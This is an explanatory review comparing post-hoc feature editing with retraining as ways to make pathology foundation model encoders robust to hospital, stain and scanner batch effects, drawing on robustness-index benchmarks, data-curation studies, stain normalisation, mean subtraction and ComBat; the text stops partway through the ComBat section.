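# Post-hoc editing versus retraining for robustness of pretrained foundation models

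## What is wrong with a pretrained model's features, and where can it be fixed?

A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad data, usually without labels for any particular task, that other people then reuse for many tasks. For images, the reusable part is the encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers called its features, or embedding. Someone who wants to detect tumours in tissue usually runs their images through an existing encoder, keeps its weights frozen, and trains a small task model on the features. This requires fewer labels than training a network from scratch, which matters in medicine because experts have to do the labelling. However, every model built this way inherits any flaws in the features.

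Robustness here means that features and predictions stay stable when irrelevant conditions change, such as the hospital, scanner or stain. If an encoder lacks it, developers can pretrain the encoder again, or users can leave the encoder unchanged and edit the features after extraction. There are also options in between. Most of the direct evidence comparing these approaches comes from medicine, especially digital pathology, the computer analysis of scanned tissue slides.

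### A slide's way through the pipeline

Suppose a laboratory in Utrecht receives a lymph node from a breast cancer patient and has to find out whether the cancer has spread to it. A technician cuts a thin section, stains it and scans it. The image is far too large for an encoder to process at once, so software cuts it into tiles, commonly 224 pixels on a side.

The encoder that receives these tiles has already been trained. One example is Phikon-v2, a publicly available pathology encoder that turns each tile into 1,024 numbers. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) lists it as having 307 million parameters and being trained on roughly 456 million tiles from about 58,000 slides. The training was self-supervised, meaning that the training signal came from the images themselves and no pathologist had to label them.

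The task model takes those numbers and returns "tumour" or "normal". It can be as simple as a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The full sequence is pretraining data, encoder, features and task model, and the hospital in Utrecht usually controls only the last two.

### How the hospital gets into the features

The university hospitals in Utrecht and Nijmegen both contributed to Camelyon, a public collection of lymph-node images, but the Utrecht tiles are markedly more purple. The hospitals also used scanners from different manufacturers. A systematic difference that arises from how people collected or processed the samples is called a batch effect. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) traces such differences in pathology to tissue processing, staining reagents and scanning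 equipment.

Nothing in self-supervised learning filters these differences out. The training rewards features that capture recurring structure, as Grisi and colleagues explain, and one hospital's shade of purple recurs across its tiles as reliably as any biological structure. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, show this effect in Phikon-v2. They clustered the encoder's features for tiles from five Dutch hospitals without using any labels, then measured how well the clusters matched the hospital and the presence of tumour, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement was 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for the presence of tumour. Features from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model grouped together, while those from the other two, each with a different scanner, formed separate clusters.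 This suggests that the scanner accounts for a good part of the hospital signal in this collection, although a hospital label always combines several causes.

A batch effect in the features is harmful only when it correlates with the label. If Utrecht had sent mostly tumour tiles and Nijmegen mostly normal ones, a classifier could score well from the purple colour alone, ignoring the cells. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task is called a shortcut. This shortcut would also work on test data from the same two hospitals with the same imbalance, so the test would not expose it, but it would fail on a tumour from Nijmegen. BIFOLD, a machine-learning institute in Berlin, describes a case from its own research in which a model confidently classified a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital that the model had associated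 with healthy tissue.

This problem would affect only one product if the network had a single purpose, but a shared encoder can spread it to many. Patho-Bench, a public suite of tests for pathology encoders, contains 95 tasks, from tumour grading to survival prediction, and for a given encoder they all start from the same kind of features. Each task has its own training data and therefore its own accidental links between hospital and label, which the encoder's developers cannot know in advance. If the hospital is easy to read from the features, any of the 95 task models may learn to rely on it, and the people who train them may each have to discover the problem separately.

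### The robustness index

A linear probe tests whether features contain information about an attribute by freezing the encoder and training a linear classifier on its features to predict that attribute. If the classifier can accurately predict the hospital, the features contain that information. The robustness index is used to measure whether the hospital or the tissue has more influence on which tiles the encoder places close together, because probe accuracy does not show this.

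The first step in computing the index is to find, for each tile, the *k* tiles from other slides whose features are nearest to its own. One then sorts the resulting pairs by whether they share a biological class and whether they share a medical centre.

| | Same centre | Other centre |
|---|---|---|
| **Same class** | SS: dropped | SO: evidence for biology |
| **Other class** | OS: evidence for the centre | OO: dropped |

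Two tumour tiles from Utrecht may be close because both show tumour or because both are purple, so an SS pair settles nothing. An OO pair shares neither property. What remains is the contest between tumour tiles from different hospitals (SO) and tiles from one hospital that show different tissue (OS). Adding up over all tiles gives

$$\text{robustness index} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

which runs from 0, where the centre decides every informative pair, to 1, where biology does. If an encoder produces 700 SO pairs and 300 OS pairs, its index is 700 / 1,000 = 0.70.

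Values above 1 in the older literature come from an earlier version of the index, which de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) introduced in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. That version divides all same-class neighbours by all same-centre neighbours, which is (SS + SO) / (SS + OS) in the notation above, not SO / OS. The uninformative SS pairs are counted in both the numerator and the denominator, so they pull the result towards 1. Suppose the encoder with 700 and 300 informative pairs also has 8,900 SS pairs. The old formula gives 9,600 / 9,200, or about 1.04. With no SS pairs, it would give 700 / 300, or about 2.33. The current index is 0.70 in both cases.

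Exact conversion between the scales therefore requires knowing the number of SS pairs. When SO equals OS, the old ratio is 1 and the current index is 0.5, and any encoder that scores above 1 on the old ratio for a given set of neighbours also scores above 0.5 on the current index. The table lists the old ratios, which de Jong and colleagues computed on tumour slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA, a large American archive), beside values of the current index that Filiot and colleagues report for the same encoders.

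| Encoder | Old ratio, TCGA | Index, TCGA | Index, Camelyon | Index, oesophageal tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

Three of the four encoders fall on the hospital side of the midpoint in the first column and on the biology side in the second. The change of formula cannot explain this, because the midpoints coincide. The two measurements also used different tiles, different centres and different ways of choosing neighbourhoods. Phikon-v2's index varies even more between datasets under a single formula, from 0.77 on oesophageal tissue to 0.02 on the lymph nodes of the running example. An index value describes an encoder on a particular collection of images and is not a fixed property of the encoder.

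Grisi and colleagues examined other weaknesses of the index on Camelyon. The usual procedure for choosing *k* gives each tile only 11 neighbours, and most of these are SS pairs. A tile with no SO or OS pairs among its neighbours drops out of the calculation. Only 10 to 46% of tiles counted, depending on the encoder, so two encoders' scores may be based on different tiles. The index also ignores how far away the neighbours are. To address both problems, they propose a margin that compares, for every tile, the distance to its nearest SO neighbours with the distance to its nearest OS neighbours. The margin ranks the encoders in almost the same order as the index (rank correlation 0.95), which is some evidence that the cruder index is good enough for comparing models.

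### What the measurements found

De Jong and colleagues passed 2,000 tiles from five cancer types and five medical centres through ten foundation models. Linear classifiers identified the centre from the features with 93 to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69 to 83%. Some of that difference is unsurprising, because a single tile may not contain enough tissue to reveal the cancer type but always carries the centre's stain.

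Their analysis of errors is more telling, because it shows that the centre was already causing mistakes in a dataset where nobody had deliberately tied it to the diagnosis. They classified each tile by a vote among its nearest neighbours and then, for each misclassified tile, looked at the neighbours that had voted for the wrong class. They used only the two cancer types for which all five centres had supplied slides, so if an encoder's features carried no information about the centre, about one in five of these misleading neighbours would come from the tile's own centre. The share was higher for every encoder. For Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre more than 95% of the time.

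De Jong and colleagues also tested logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, which could learn to ignore the features that encode the centre, whereas voting among neighbours uses all the features at once. The tiles it misclassified tended to be those on which the neighbour vote had gone wrong because of the centre. This is weaker evidence than the vote itself, because an ambiguous tile is hard for any classifier, but it does not suggest that logistic regression avoids the problem.

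PathoROB, a public benchmark from researchers at BIFOLD, the pathology company Aignostics and partner institutions, extended the test to 20 foundation models. Its four datasets contain around 100,000 tiles covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, balanced so that neither class nor centre predicts the other. According to BIFOLD, linear probes identified the hospital of origin with 88 to 98% accuracy, and all 20 models showed robustness deficits. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models and a correlation of 0.69 between training data size and robustness. BIFOLD adds that models trained on images together with text reports were also among the better ones.

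BIFOLD is reporting on its own researchers' work, and Aignostics uses PathoROB scores to advertise its own foundation model. However, the main diagnosis does not depend on either organisation. Grisi and colleagues, at Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen, ran 20 pathology encoders on the benchmark's lymph-node tiles. A simple nearest-neighbour vote identified the medical centre each tile came from with 91–100% accuracy, and told tumour from normal tissue with 93–99% accuracy. Both signals are therefore nearly always present, and the encoders differ in which one dominates when the two compete.

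Phikon-v2 shows how easily high accuracy can hide this problem. It separates tumour from normal tissue with 95% accuracy on these tiles, yet about 98% of its informative neighbour pairs match in hospital and differ in tissue. A tumour tile from Utrecht is closest to other tumour tiles from Utrecht, then to normal tiles from Utrecht, and much less close to any tumour tile from Nijmegen. This rarely causes errors as long as the task model trains on both hospitals in balanced proportions.

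Grisi and colleagues also tested the effect of unbalanced proportions. Following PathoROB's protocol, they trained linear classifiers on a series of equal-sized datasets in which the link between hospital and tissue grew from none to complete, and tested each classifier on balanced data. Encoders with a higher robustness index lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 across three datasets. A similar experiment on prostate biopsies used encoders that summarise a whole slide. Averaged over the series, classifiers built on MOOZY lost 6.5% of their above-chance accuracy, and those built on Prov-GigaPath lost 24.5%. The index thus predicts accuracy loss, at least when the test tiles come from hospitals that also appear in the training data. Performance at new hospitals correlated less strongly with the distance-based margin (0.64 on Camelyon), presumably because a new hospital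 brings difficulties besides the engineered link between hospital and tissue.

Even the best encoders are robust only on average. Virchow2 had the highest typical margin on the lymph-node tiles, but the hospital still outweighed or equalled biology for 13% of tiles, compared with 99% for Hibou-L, at the other end. As a control in the same experiment, Grisi and colleagues included an encoder trained on ordinary photographs. Its index of 0.56 was higher than that of 12 of the 20 pathology encoders. The comparison is uneven, because this encoder was also the worst at recognising tumours and far more of its tiles entered the calculation. Still, the result is weak evidence that pretraining on slides can teach an encoder to recognise the hospital as well as the disease.

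*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports more positive results. In its controlled experiments on soft-tissue tumours with seven AI models, several foundation models showed "encouraging robustness" to changes of stain and scanner, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied staining. These results are compatible with the negative ones, because a classifier can handle a new stain well unless its training data rewarded relying on the old one, in which case it can fail badly.

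Not every trace of a tile's origin is an artefact. Ebbert and Della Corte took nine prostate biopsies from nine patients at one institution and tested whether features from seven encoders could identify which slide a tile came from. The predictions were right 81 to 90% of the time, against 11% by chance. Classifiers graded tissue correctly in 72 to 80% of cases within a slide, but in only 47 to 60% on a slide they had not seen. Slides differ in the patient's own tissue as well as in staining. HistoEncoder, the only one of the seven trained specifically on prostate tissue, had the strongest trace of the slide and also the best accuracy on unseen slides. Erasing all information about a tile's origin could therefore remove useful biology.

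### Four places to intervene

Developers and users can intervene at each stage. Developers can change the pretraining data, for instance by collecting slides from more hospitals or balancing the slides they have, so that the encoder learns less about the hospital. They can also change the encoder's weights, by training an existing encoder a little further so that it produces similar features for the same tissue under different stains and scanners. Users can transform the features after extraction, for example by subtracting what is typical of each hospital. Whoever trains the task model can add a robustness loss, a term in the training objective that penalises the model for depending on irrelevant conditions. Stain normalisation, an older remedy, adjusts the colours of the image before it enters the encoder. It is closer to editing features than to training an encoder, because neither changes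 the encoder's weights.

Retraining, encoder adaptation and post-hoc editing need to be distinguished, because authors use the terms loosely. Retraining means pretraining the encoder again, from scratch or on changed data. Encoder adaptation means briefly training an existing encoder further, or pruning it, to produce one meant to serve all later tasks as the original did. Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv did this to ten pathology encoders and present it as an alternative to retraining from scratch. Post-hoc editing changes only the features, not the weights. A hospital with an archive of stored features can apply an edit to the archive directly, but after retraining or adaptation it has to run every slide through the new encoder.

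Researchers disagree about whether post-hoc correction is good enough. De Jong and colleagues doubted that anyone could remove the hospital's influence after training without bias. They argued that the directions in feature space that encode the hospital probably overlap with those that encode biology, and that properties such as cancer risk are likely to be correlated with the hospital because hospitals treat different patients. BIFOLD's summary of PathoROB, a project de Jong also worked on, is more hopeful, reporting that post-hoc corrections substantially reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate it.

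## How much does curating the pretraining data help?

If developers could make models robust by curating the pretraining data, downstream users would not have to address robustness themselves. Encoders trained on more data tend to be more robust, but it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the data.

"Curation" covers several practices with different likely effects. The simplest is collecting more data of the same kind. More examples of rare tissue should improve the encoder's biological features, but they do not make the hospital harder to detect, because new tiles from Utrecht are as purple as the existing ones.

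Developers can also collect slides from more hospitals. This widens the range of stains and scanners in the training data, so a new hospital's slides are less likely to look unfamiliar. The encoder may still be sensitive to the stain, because it can produce informative features for both purple and pink slides while placing the two groups far apart. "Diversity" in this literature also often refers to organs and tissue types, and adding organs does not necessarily add scanners.

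Balancing changes the proportions of groups in the data. If Utrecht supplies mostly tumour tiles, purple and tumour occur together during pretraining, and a single feature can represent both. When the groups are equally represented, purple and tumour vary independently, which favours separate features, but both remain in the data. Balancing also requires group labels, and if developers balance by discarding images, they must cut every other group to the size of the smallest.

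Filtering removes unwanted content, such as pen marks or printed text. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (Neidlinger, El Nahhas et al., 2025) found pen marks on 90% of the slides sampled from one patient cohort and 22% from another. Task models built on several encoders sometimes gave weight to those marks. The marks did no harm here because they were equally common in all classes. A filter could remove such marks before they cause harm, but it could not remove the stain, because every slide has one.

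### Why self-supervised training learns the stain

Developers train most recent pathology encoders with a method called DINOv2. The method takes randomly altered crops of the same image and trains a "student" network to match the features that a "teacher" network produces for other crops (*Diversity Over Scale*, 2025). Two crops of one Utrecht tile show related tissue, but they also share a stain and a scanner, and the student can use anything they share to match the features. Random colour changes make the stain a less reliable cue, but they do not affect tissue thickness, cutting angle or scanner optics. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026) reports that these also carry information about the hospital.

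This procedure never treats a tumour from Utrecht and one from Nijmegen as a matching pair, so adding hospitals to the dataset does not directly train the model to give the two tumours similar features.

In contrastive learning, a related family of methods, adding more hospitals could even make the hospital more useful to encode. The encoder is trained to pick out the matching view of an image from the other images in a batch. If a batch contains 256 tiles split equally between two hospitals, recognising the hospital still leaves 127 wrong candidates. If the tiles are split equally among 32 hospitals, it leaves only seven. Filling each batch from a single hospital would remove this advantage, so how developers group the data can matter as well as which data they collect.

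### Do larger datasets produce more robust encoders?

The main evidence that more pretraining data helps is the PathoROB correlation of 0.69 between data size and robustness, which Ebbert and Della Corte cite. It comes from only 20 encoders, so the 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.4 to 0.9 by a standard approximation. A bigger problem is that the datasets weren't assigned to encoders at random, and developers with more slides usually also have larger networks, newer training methods and more varied slides. BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data did best, which doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of data diversity.

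Comparing successive versions of the same encoder removes some of the differences between developers. The table combines training details and robustness ratios from Ebbert and Della Corte with diversity scores from Neidlinger and colleagues' supplement. The ratios are de Jong and colleagues' original ones, on the older scale. The diversity score is the Shannon entropy of the pretraining data, which rises as the data are spread more evenly over more categories.

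| Encoder | Parameters | Pretraining data | Diversity | Old robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 632 million | 1.5 million slides | 3.31 | 0.93 |
| Virchow2 | 632 million | 3.1 million slides | 3.97 | 1.20 |
| UNI | 307 million | 100,000 slides | 4.03 | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | about 632 million | over 350,000 slides | – | 0.93 |
| Phikon | 86 million | 40 million tiles | – | 0.84 |
| Phikon-v2 | about 300 million | about 460 million tiles | – | 0.74 |

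The two Virchow models are the best evidence that more data helps, since they have the same architecture and the ratio rose from 0.93 to 1.20 as the number of slides doubled. But the data also became more diverse, so the improvement could come from either change. Phikon-v2 had more than ten times as many tiles as Phikon and a larger network, yet its ratio was lower. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale either, because the developers changed the training method and Phikon was trained on TCGA, the archive on which de Jong and colleagues measured robustness. UNI's ratio came within 0.05 of the first Virchow's with a fifteenth of the slides.

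Virchow2's advantage also depends on the measurement. On Ebbert and Della Corte's prostate biopsies, it graded tissue on unseen slides correctly 47.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% for Virchow. With only nine slides, this difference may be noise, but the result provides no evidence that doubling the data helped.

Neidlinger and colleagues measured a different outcome, the accuracy of task models at hospitals that had supplied none of their training data. They compared 19 foundation models on 31 tasks. Among the image-only models, accuracy rose with the number of slides, patients and tissue sites in the pretraining data, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.74. Only two of the nine correlations were statistically significant, those between accuracy on tasks about tissue structure and the number of patients (0.73) and tissue sites (0.74). The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

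The paper concludes that "data diversity outweighs data volume", but these correlations can't support that because the two strongest are nearly equal. Its other example is CONCH, an image-text model that beat BiomedCLIP despite training on about 1.1 million image-caption pairs, compared with BiomedCLIP's 15 million. However, BiomedCLIP's pairs come from biomedicine in general, so CONCH's advantage may owe more to the relevance of its data than to its variety.

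A larger network does not seem to be a substitute for curated data. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pathology foundation models on eleven realistic image disturbances. Mid-sized encoders such as UNI2 and Virchow2 were at least as robust as larger ones. Yajnik and colleagues recommend that developers prioritise data quality over parameter count, but their experiment supports the advice about parameter count better than the advice about data quality.

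A better test would be to train the same architecture with the same method on the same number of tiles, from five hospitals in one run and fifty in another. Released encoders differ in too many other ways for comparisons between them to replace this test.

### A controlled experiment on balancing

One experiment on balancing is closer to this design, although it concerns patients' race and not the hospital. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained 22 encoders on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from one American hospital. They trained some encoders on all 180,300 training images and others on a race-balanced subset of 27,880, with 5,576 images from each of five categories.

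The team also varied the training objective. The first was self-supervised and matched two altered views of the same X-ray. The second used labels to train the encoder to predict 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture. The third matched each X-ray to its written report. The team then froze every encoder and trained a linear classifier for each finding, with one decision threshold for all patients.

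The outcome was the false positive rate, the share of patients without a finding whom the classifier flags as having it. For each classifier, the race difference is the highest rate among racial groups minus the lowest. Three objectives, two network sizes and 13 findings gave 78 pairs of classifiers that differed only in whether the encoder was pretrained on the full or the balanced data. The race difference changed significantly in 15 pairs, increasing in seven and decreasing in eight.

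Changing the objective had a larger effect. The same measure changed significantly in 19 to 30 of 52 pairs, depending on which two objectives the team compared. The median change was 0.041, or about four extra false alarms per 100 healthy patients in the worst-off group. Repeating the same training with different random seeds changed the race difference by a median of 0.013. Training on reports usually gave the smallest difference, and it gave a smaller one in 51 of 54 significant comparisons with another objective. It also produced more accurate classifiers.

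Balancing could still be useful despite this result. The balanced dataset was less than a sixth the size of the full one, so any benefit from balance had to outweigh the loss of data. The encoders also started from DINOv3, a general encoder already trained on other images, so the experiment tests balance only in a second stage of pretraining. Finally, the paired comparisons pooled test patients from two hospitals with different proportions of each race group, which mixes differences between groups with differences between hospitals.

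The most important qualification comes from a control in which Lotfinia and colleagues extracted features with a randomly initialised network. The median race difference in false positives within hospitals was 0.093 with this network, 0.089 with encoders trained on the full data and 0.096 with encoders trained on balanced data. Most of the difference therefore arises without any pretraining, so balancing the pretraining data was unlikely to remove it. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the decision threshold first. The experiment is better evidence about this race difference than about whether balancing hospitals would reduce the information about the hospital in the features.

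### Does the data or the learning method produce shortcuts?

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, argue more generally against relying on data. They hold that shortcuts in pretrained encoders come less from the data than from the learning method, which can keep the encoder from learning useful features, however much data it is trained on.

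Their medical example imitates the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when positive cases were scarce. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 images from a newer public collection on GitHub that included both positive and negative cases. The NIH X-rays were collected between 1992 and 2015, so none showed COVID-19. They extracted features with PubMedCLIP, an encoder for medical images, and trained a classifier to detect COVID-19.

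The classifier reached 88.6% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases. It classified every image from the older collection correctly, which raised the overall figure and obscured a weakness on the GitHub images. On those, balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier called 40% of the COVID-free cases positive. These figures imply that it caught about 90% of the true cases, so the weakness was mainly false alarms.

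To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, which identifies the regions that make two images similar to a model. PubMedCLIP had correctly given pairs of COVID-positive X-rays similar features, but largely because both images contained printed annotations, which have nothing to do with the lungs. Negative GitHub images could contain similar annotations, which would explain the false alarms.

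PubMedCLIP derives from CLIP, a general encoder that learns by matching images to their captions. Text inside an image often helps to identify its caption, so this objective rewards attention to text. Kauffmann and colleagues compared CLIP with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders that learn by matching crops of the same image. For pairs of garbage trucks, CLIP relied on a logo in the corner, while the other two relied on the truck. For photographs of fish, all three responded to the people in the picture and hardly to the fish. Inserting the logo into every truck image lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the fish photographs without people and rebalancing the classes lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins.

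The difference between CLIP and the other two fits the argument, but it does not isolate the learning method, because CLIP also learned from different images. A smaller experiment in the same paper is more convincing. A simple detector looked for manufacturing defects by measuring how far a product image lies from images of intact products. After a harmless change in how software resized the images, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Changing only the distance formula, with the same training images, made the detector either more fragile or more robust. The method must be responsible for that difference, although this detector is very different from a foundation model.

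The medical case can also support filtering the pretraining data, because the annotations were part of the images and an encoder cannot learn to rely on text that a filter has removed. Kauffmann and colleagues instead removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text. That approach makes sense when an encoder has already learned the cue, but it does not show that filtering would have failed.

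Zhang and colleagues also fault the learning objective, in their case for pathology models. Their benchmark, MOSAIC, presents a reference tile with two candidates. One shows the same tissue as the reference but comes from a different slide or institution, and the other shows different tissue from the same slide or institution. Guessing gives 50%. On breast cancer slides from the TIGER collection, five pathology encoders chose the tile with matching tissue only 19 to 23% of the time, which means that the slide usually influenced their choice more than the tissue did. General-purpose multimodal language models scored 35 to 46%. Zhang and colleagues fault the objective because, they report, more training data did not solve the problem for pathology encoders.

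Their own results complicate this conclusion, because DINOv2, which was trained on general images, scored 36% on the same task, well above all five pathology encoders. On another breast cancer dataset it scored 55%, while the pathology encoders scored 44 to 46%. Most pathology encoders also use the DINOv2 method, so the objective alone cannot explain why they did worse. A more natural explanation is that general images contain no tissue stains, so training on them does less to teach an encoder to tell stains apart. Consistent with this, the encoder trained on photographs in Grisi and colleagues' experiment had a higher robustness index than most pathology encoders. On a colorectal cancer dataset, however, Virchow2 and another pathology encoder beat DINOv2, so specialised pretraining is not always worse.

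The comparison with language models is also uneven, because Zhang and colleagues instructed them to ignore differences in staining and imaging, and an encoder cannot take instructions. On the second breast cancer dataset, the image encoder inside one language model, Qwen3.5, scored 44% alone, while the complete model scored 55%. The advantage therefore seems to come from how the complete model compares images, not from more robust image features.

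The best-known evidence that data matters comes from CLIP, which loses much less accuracy than earlier image classifiers on unusual versions of familiar objects, such as sketches. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, tested several possible explanations, including the amount of data, the use of language and the contrastive objective, and found that the diversity of the training images accounted for most of the gain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the visual styles used in the tests from a set of web images and trained CLIP models on the rest. Much of the advantage disappeared, so a good part of CLIP's robustness comes from having seen similar images in training.

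These findings are compatible with Kauffmann and colleagues' results because the two concern different kinds of failure. Varied data helped CLIP handle sketches, but it still relied on logos. For pathology, this suggests that training on slides from many scanners would help an encoder produce usable features for those scanners, but might not stop it from encoding which scanner made each slide. A model learns a shortcut only when the data contain a cue and the objective makes that cue useful. Filtering can remove cues such as pen marks or captions. Stain and scanner effects are present in every slide, so changing the objective looks more promising for them than collecting more slides.

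### Encoders built with robustness as a goal

Aignostics released the pathology encoder Atlas 2 with the Mayo Clinic in January 2026, and BIFOLD describes it as a response to the trade-offs between accuracy and robustness that PathoROB had revealed. According to *Atlas 2* (2026), the model and two related models were trained on 5.5 million slides, the largest dataset for a pathology foundation model at the time, and achieved state-of-the-art accuracy, robustness and efficiency across 80 public benchmarks. All the slides came from Charité in Berlin, LMU Munich and the Mayo Clinic, so the dataset is exceptionally large, but not obviously exceptional in the variety of hospitals it covers.

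GenBio-PathFM, an openly available encoder with 1.1 billion parameters, relies on data selection instead. *GenBio-PathFM* argues that simply adding slides is inefficient because common tissue patterns dominate the training. The developers used software to favour varied tissue patterns and drew only on public data. They report state-of-the-art accuracy and robustness, including on PathoROB, with a fraction of the data used to train other leading models. *Diversity Over Scale* similarly argues that developers can train on fewer tiles if the slides are more varied.

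If both sets of claims hold up, millions of private slides are not necessary for a high robustness score. That would not show that selecting varied tissue produces one. GenBio-PathFM's developers also changed the learning method, combining DINO with another self-supervised technique called JEPA, so the effect of the data cannot be separated from that of the method. Both sets of claims also come from the encoders' own developers, who had PathoROB available as a target. *HERO* (2026), which presents another encoder designed for robustness, notes that current evaluations measure sensitivity to hospital and scanner on individual tiles. The field still lacks tests of whether predictions for whole slides, such as a patient's prognosis, stay reliable across institutions.

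## How can features be corrected after extraction?

A hospital that uses a released encoder can't change what the encoder has learned, but it can change the images that go in or the features that come out. Pathologists adjusted images long before foundation models existed, so the case for editing features depends partly on what adjusting images fails to correct.

### Stain normalisation

Stain normalisation recolours each tile to match a reference before it enters the encoder. Reinhard's method shifts and stretches the colour channels until their average and spread match those of the reference. Macenko's method estimates the colours of the two dyes in a tile, haematoxylin and eosin, and replaces them with the reference colours. Neither method needs labels or any stored data beyond the reference statistics, so both work on tiles from an unseen hospital. But both need the image, so they can't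 correct stored features.

*Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods with nine pathology encoders. On lymph-node slides from Utrecht and Nijmegen, linear probes still identified the hospital with over 97% accuracy for most encoders after normalisation. On lung cancer slides from five centres, the figure was over 80%. Normalisation had a stronger effect on classifiers that rely on distances between tiles. Kömen and colleagues infer that it removes the most prominent part of a hospital's signature and leaves subtler parts that a linear classifier can still use.

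Those remaining parts are enough to mislead a task model. The team trained tumour classifiers on 30,000 tiles, varying the link between hospital and tissue from none to complete, and tested them on tiles with the link reversed. Accuracy was above 90% when there was no link and below chance when the link was complete. Normalisation helped when the training data were unbalanced, but accuracy stayed below chance when the link was complete.

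Normalisation can help in less extreme conditions. In *Histopathology Image Normalization via Latent Manifold Compaction*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of dividing cells on slides from one scanner and tested it on slides from two others. Macenko's method raised the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cells and false alarms, from 0.37 to 0.48, and StainFuser, a newer method that uses a generative image model, raised it to 0.44. The researchers were promoting their own small stain-invariant encoder, which scored 0.63, so they had no incentive to tune the older methods carefully.

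### Subtracting each centre's mean

The simplest edit to the features assumes that a hospital's stain and scanner shift all its tiles by about the same amount in the same direction. If so, one can estimate the shift from the hospital's average and subtract it. For a feature vector *f* from centre *c*,

$$f' = f - \mu_c + \mu$$

where μ<sub>c</sub> is the centre's mean vector and μ is the mean over all centres. Adding μ back only returns the features to their usual range, so the example below leaves it out.

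Suppose an encoder outputs just two numbers per tile, and that tiles of the same kind from the same hospital are identical.

| | Nijmegen | Utrecht |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | (0, 0) | (1, 4) |
| **Tumour** | (2, 0) | (3, 4) |

Tumour adds 2 to the first number. Coming from Utrecht adds 1 to the first number and 4 to the second. An Utrecht tumour tile is therefore 2 units from a normal Utrecht tile and about 4.1 units from a Nijmegen tumour tile, a pattern that the robustness index penalises.

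If half of each hospital's tiles show tumour, the hospital means are (1, 0) and (2, 4). Subtracting each hospital's mean from its own features puts normal tissue at (−1, 0) and tumour at (1, 0) for both hospitals, so the features no longer reveal which hospital a tile came from.

If three-quarters of Utrecht's tiles show tumour but only one-quarter of Nijmegen's do, the means become (2.5, 4) and (0.5, 0). After subtraction, Utrecht's tumour tiles are at (0.5, 0), exactly halfway between Nijmegen's normal tiles at (−0.5, 0) and its tumour tiles at (1.5, 0). Utrecht's mean depended partly on its proportion of tumour tiles, so the method subtracted that effect too.

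The method needs no tissue labels, but it does need a hospital label for every tile, including new ones. A hospital that was not in the original data must first collect enough tiles to estimate its own mean, and the mix of tissue in those tiles should resemble the mix at the other hospitals.

### ComBat

ComBat comes from genetics, where laboratories process samples in batches that give systematically different readings. It extends mean subtraction in three ways: it can account for differences in tissue between centres, it is more cautious with small centres, and it corrects the spread of the features as well as their average. It models feature *g* of tile *j* from centre *i* as

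$$y_{ijg} = \alpha_g + x_{ij}\beta_g + \gamma_{ig} + \delta_{ig}\,\varepsilon_{ijg}$$

Here α is the feature's overall level and *x* is a biological covariate (for instance, 1 for tumour and 0 for normal) with effect β. The centre adds a shift γ, called its location, and multiplies the remaining variation ε by a factor δ, called its scale.

ComBat first estimates these quantities by regression. With tissue as a covariate, the regression compares tumour with tumour and normal with normal. In the unbalanced example, it recovers the true difference of (1, 4) between the hospitals, so the corrected tiles line up. Without the covariate, ComBat would repeat the error of mean subtraction. The covariate can't help if one hospital sent only tumour and the other only normal tissue, because no regression could then separate the effect of hospital from the effect of tissue.

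The next step is shrinkage. A shift estimated from ten tiles is unreliable, so ComBat pulls it towards the centre's average shift over all features:

$$\gamma^*_{ig} = w\,\hat\gamma_{ig} + (1-w)\,\bar\gamma_i, \qquad w = \frac{n_i\tau_i^2}{n_i\tau_i^2 + \delta_{ig}^2}$$

The weight *w* depends on the number of tiles *n* and on τ², which measures how much the centre's shifts vary from feature to feature. For example, suppose τ² is 0.1, δ² is 1, the estimated shift is 0.8 and the average shift is 0.2. With ten tiles, *w* is 0.5 and ComBat uses a shift of 0.5. With 1,000 tiles, *w* is 0.99 and ComBat uses a shift of 0.79. ComBat shrinks its estimates of scale in a similar way.

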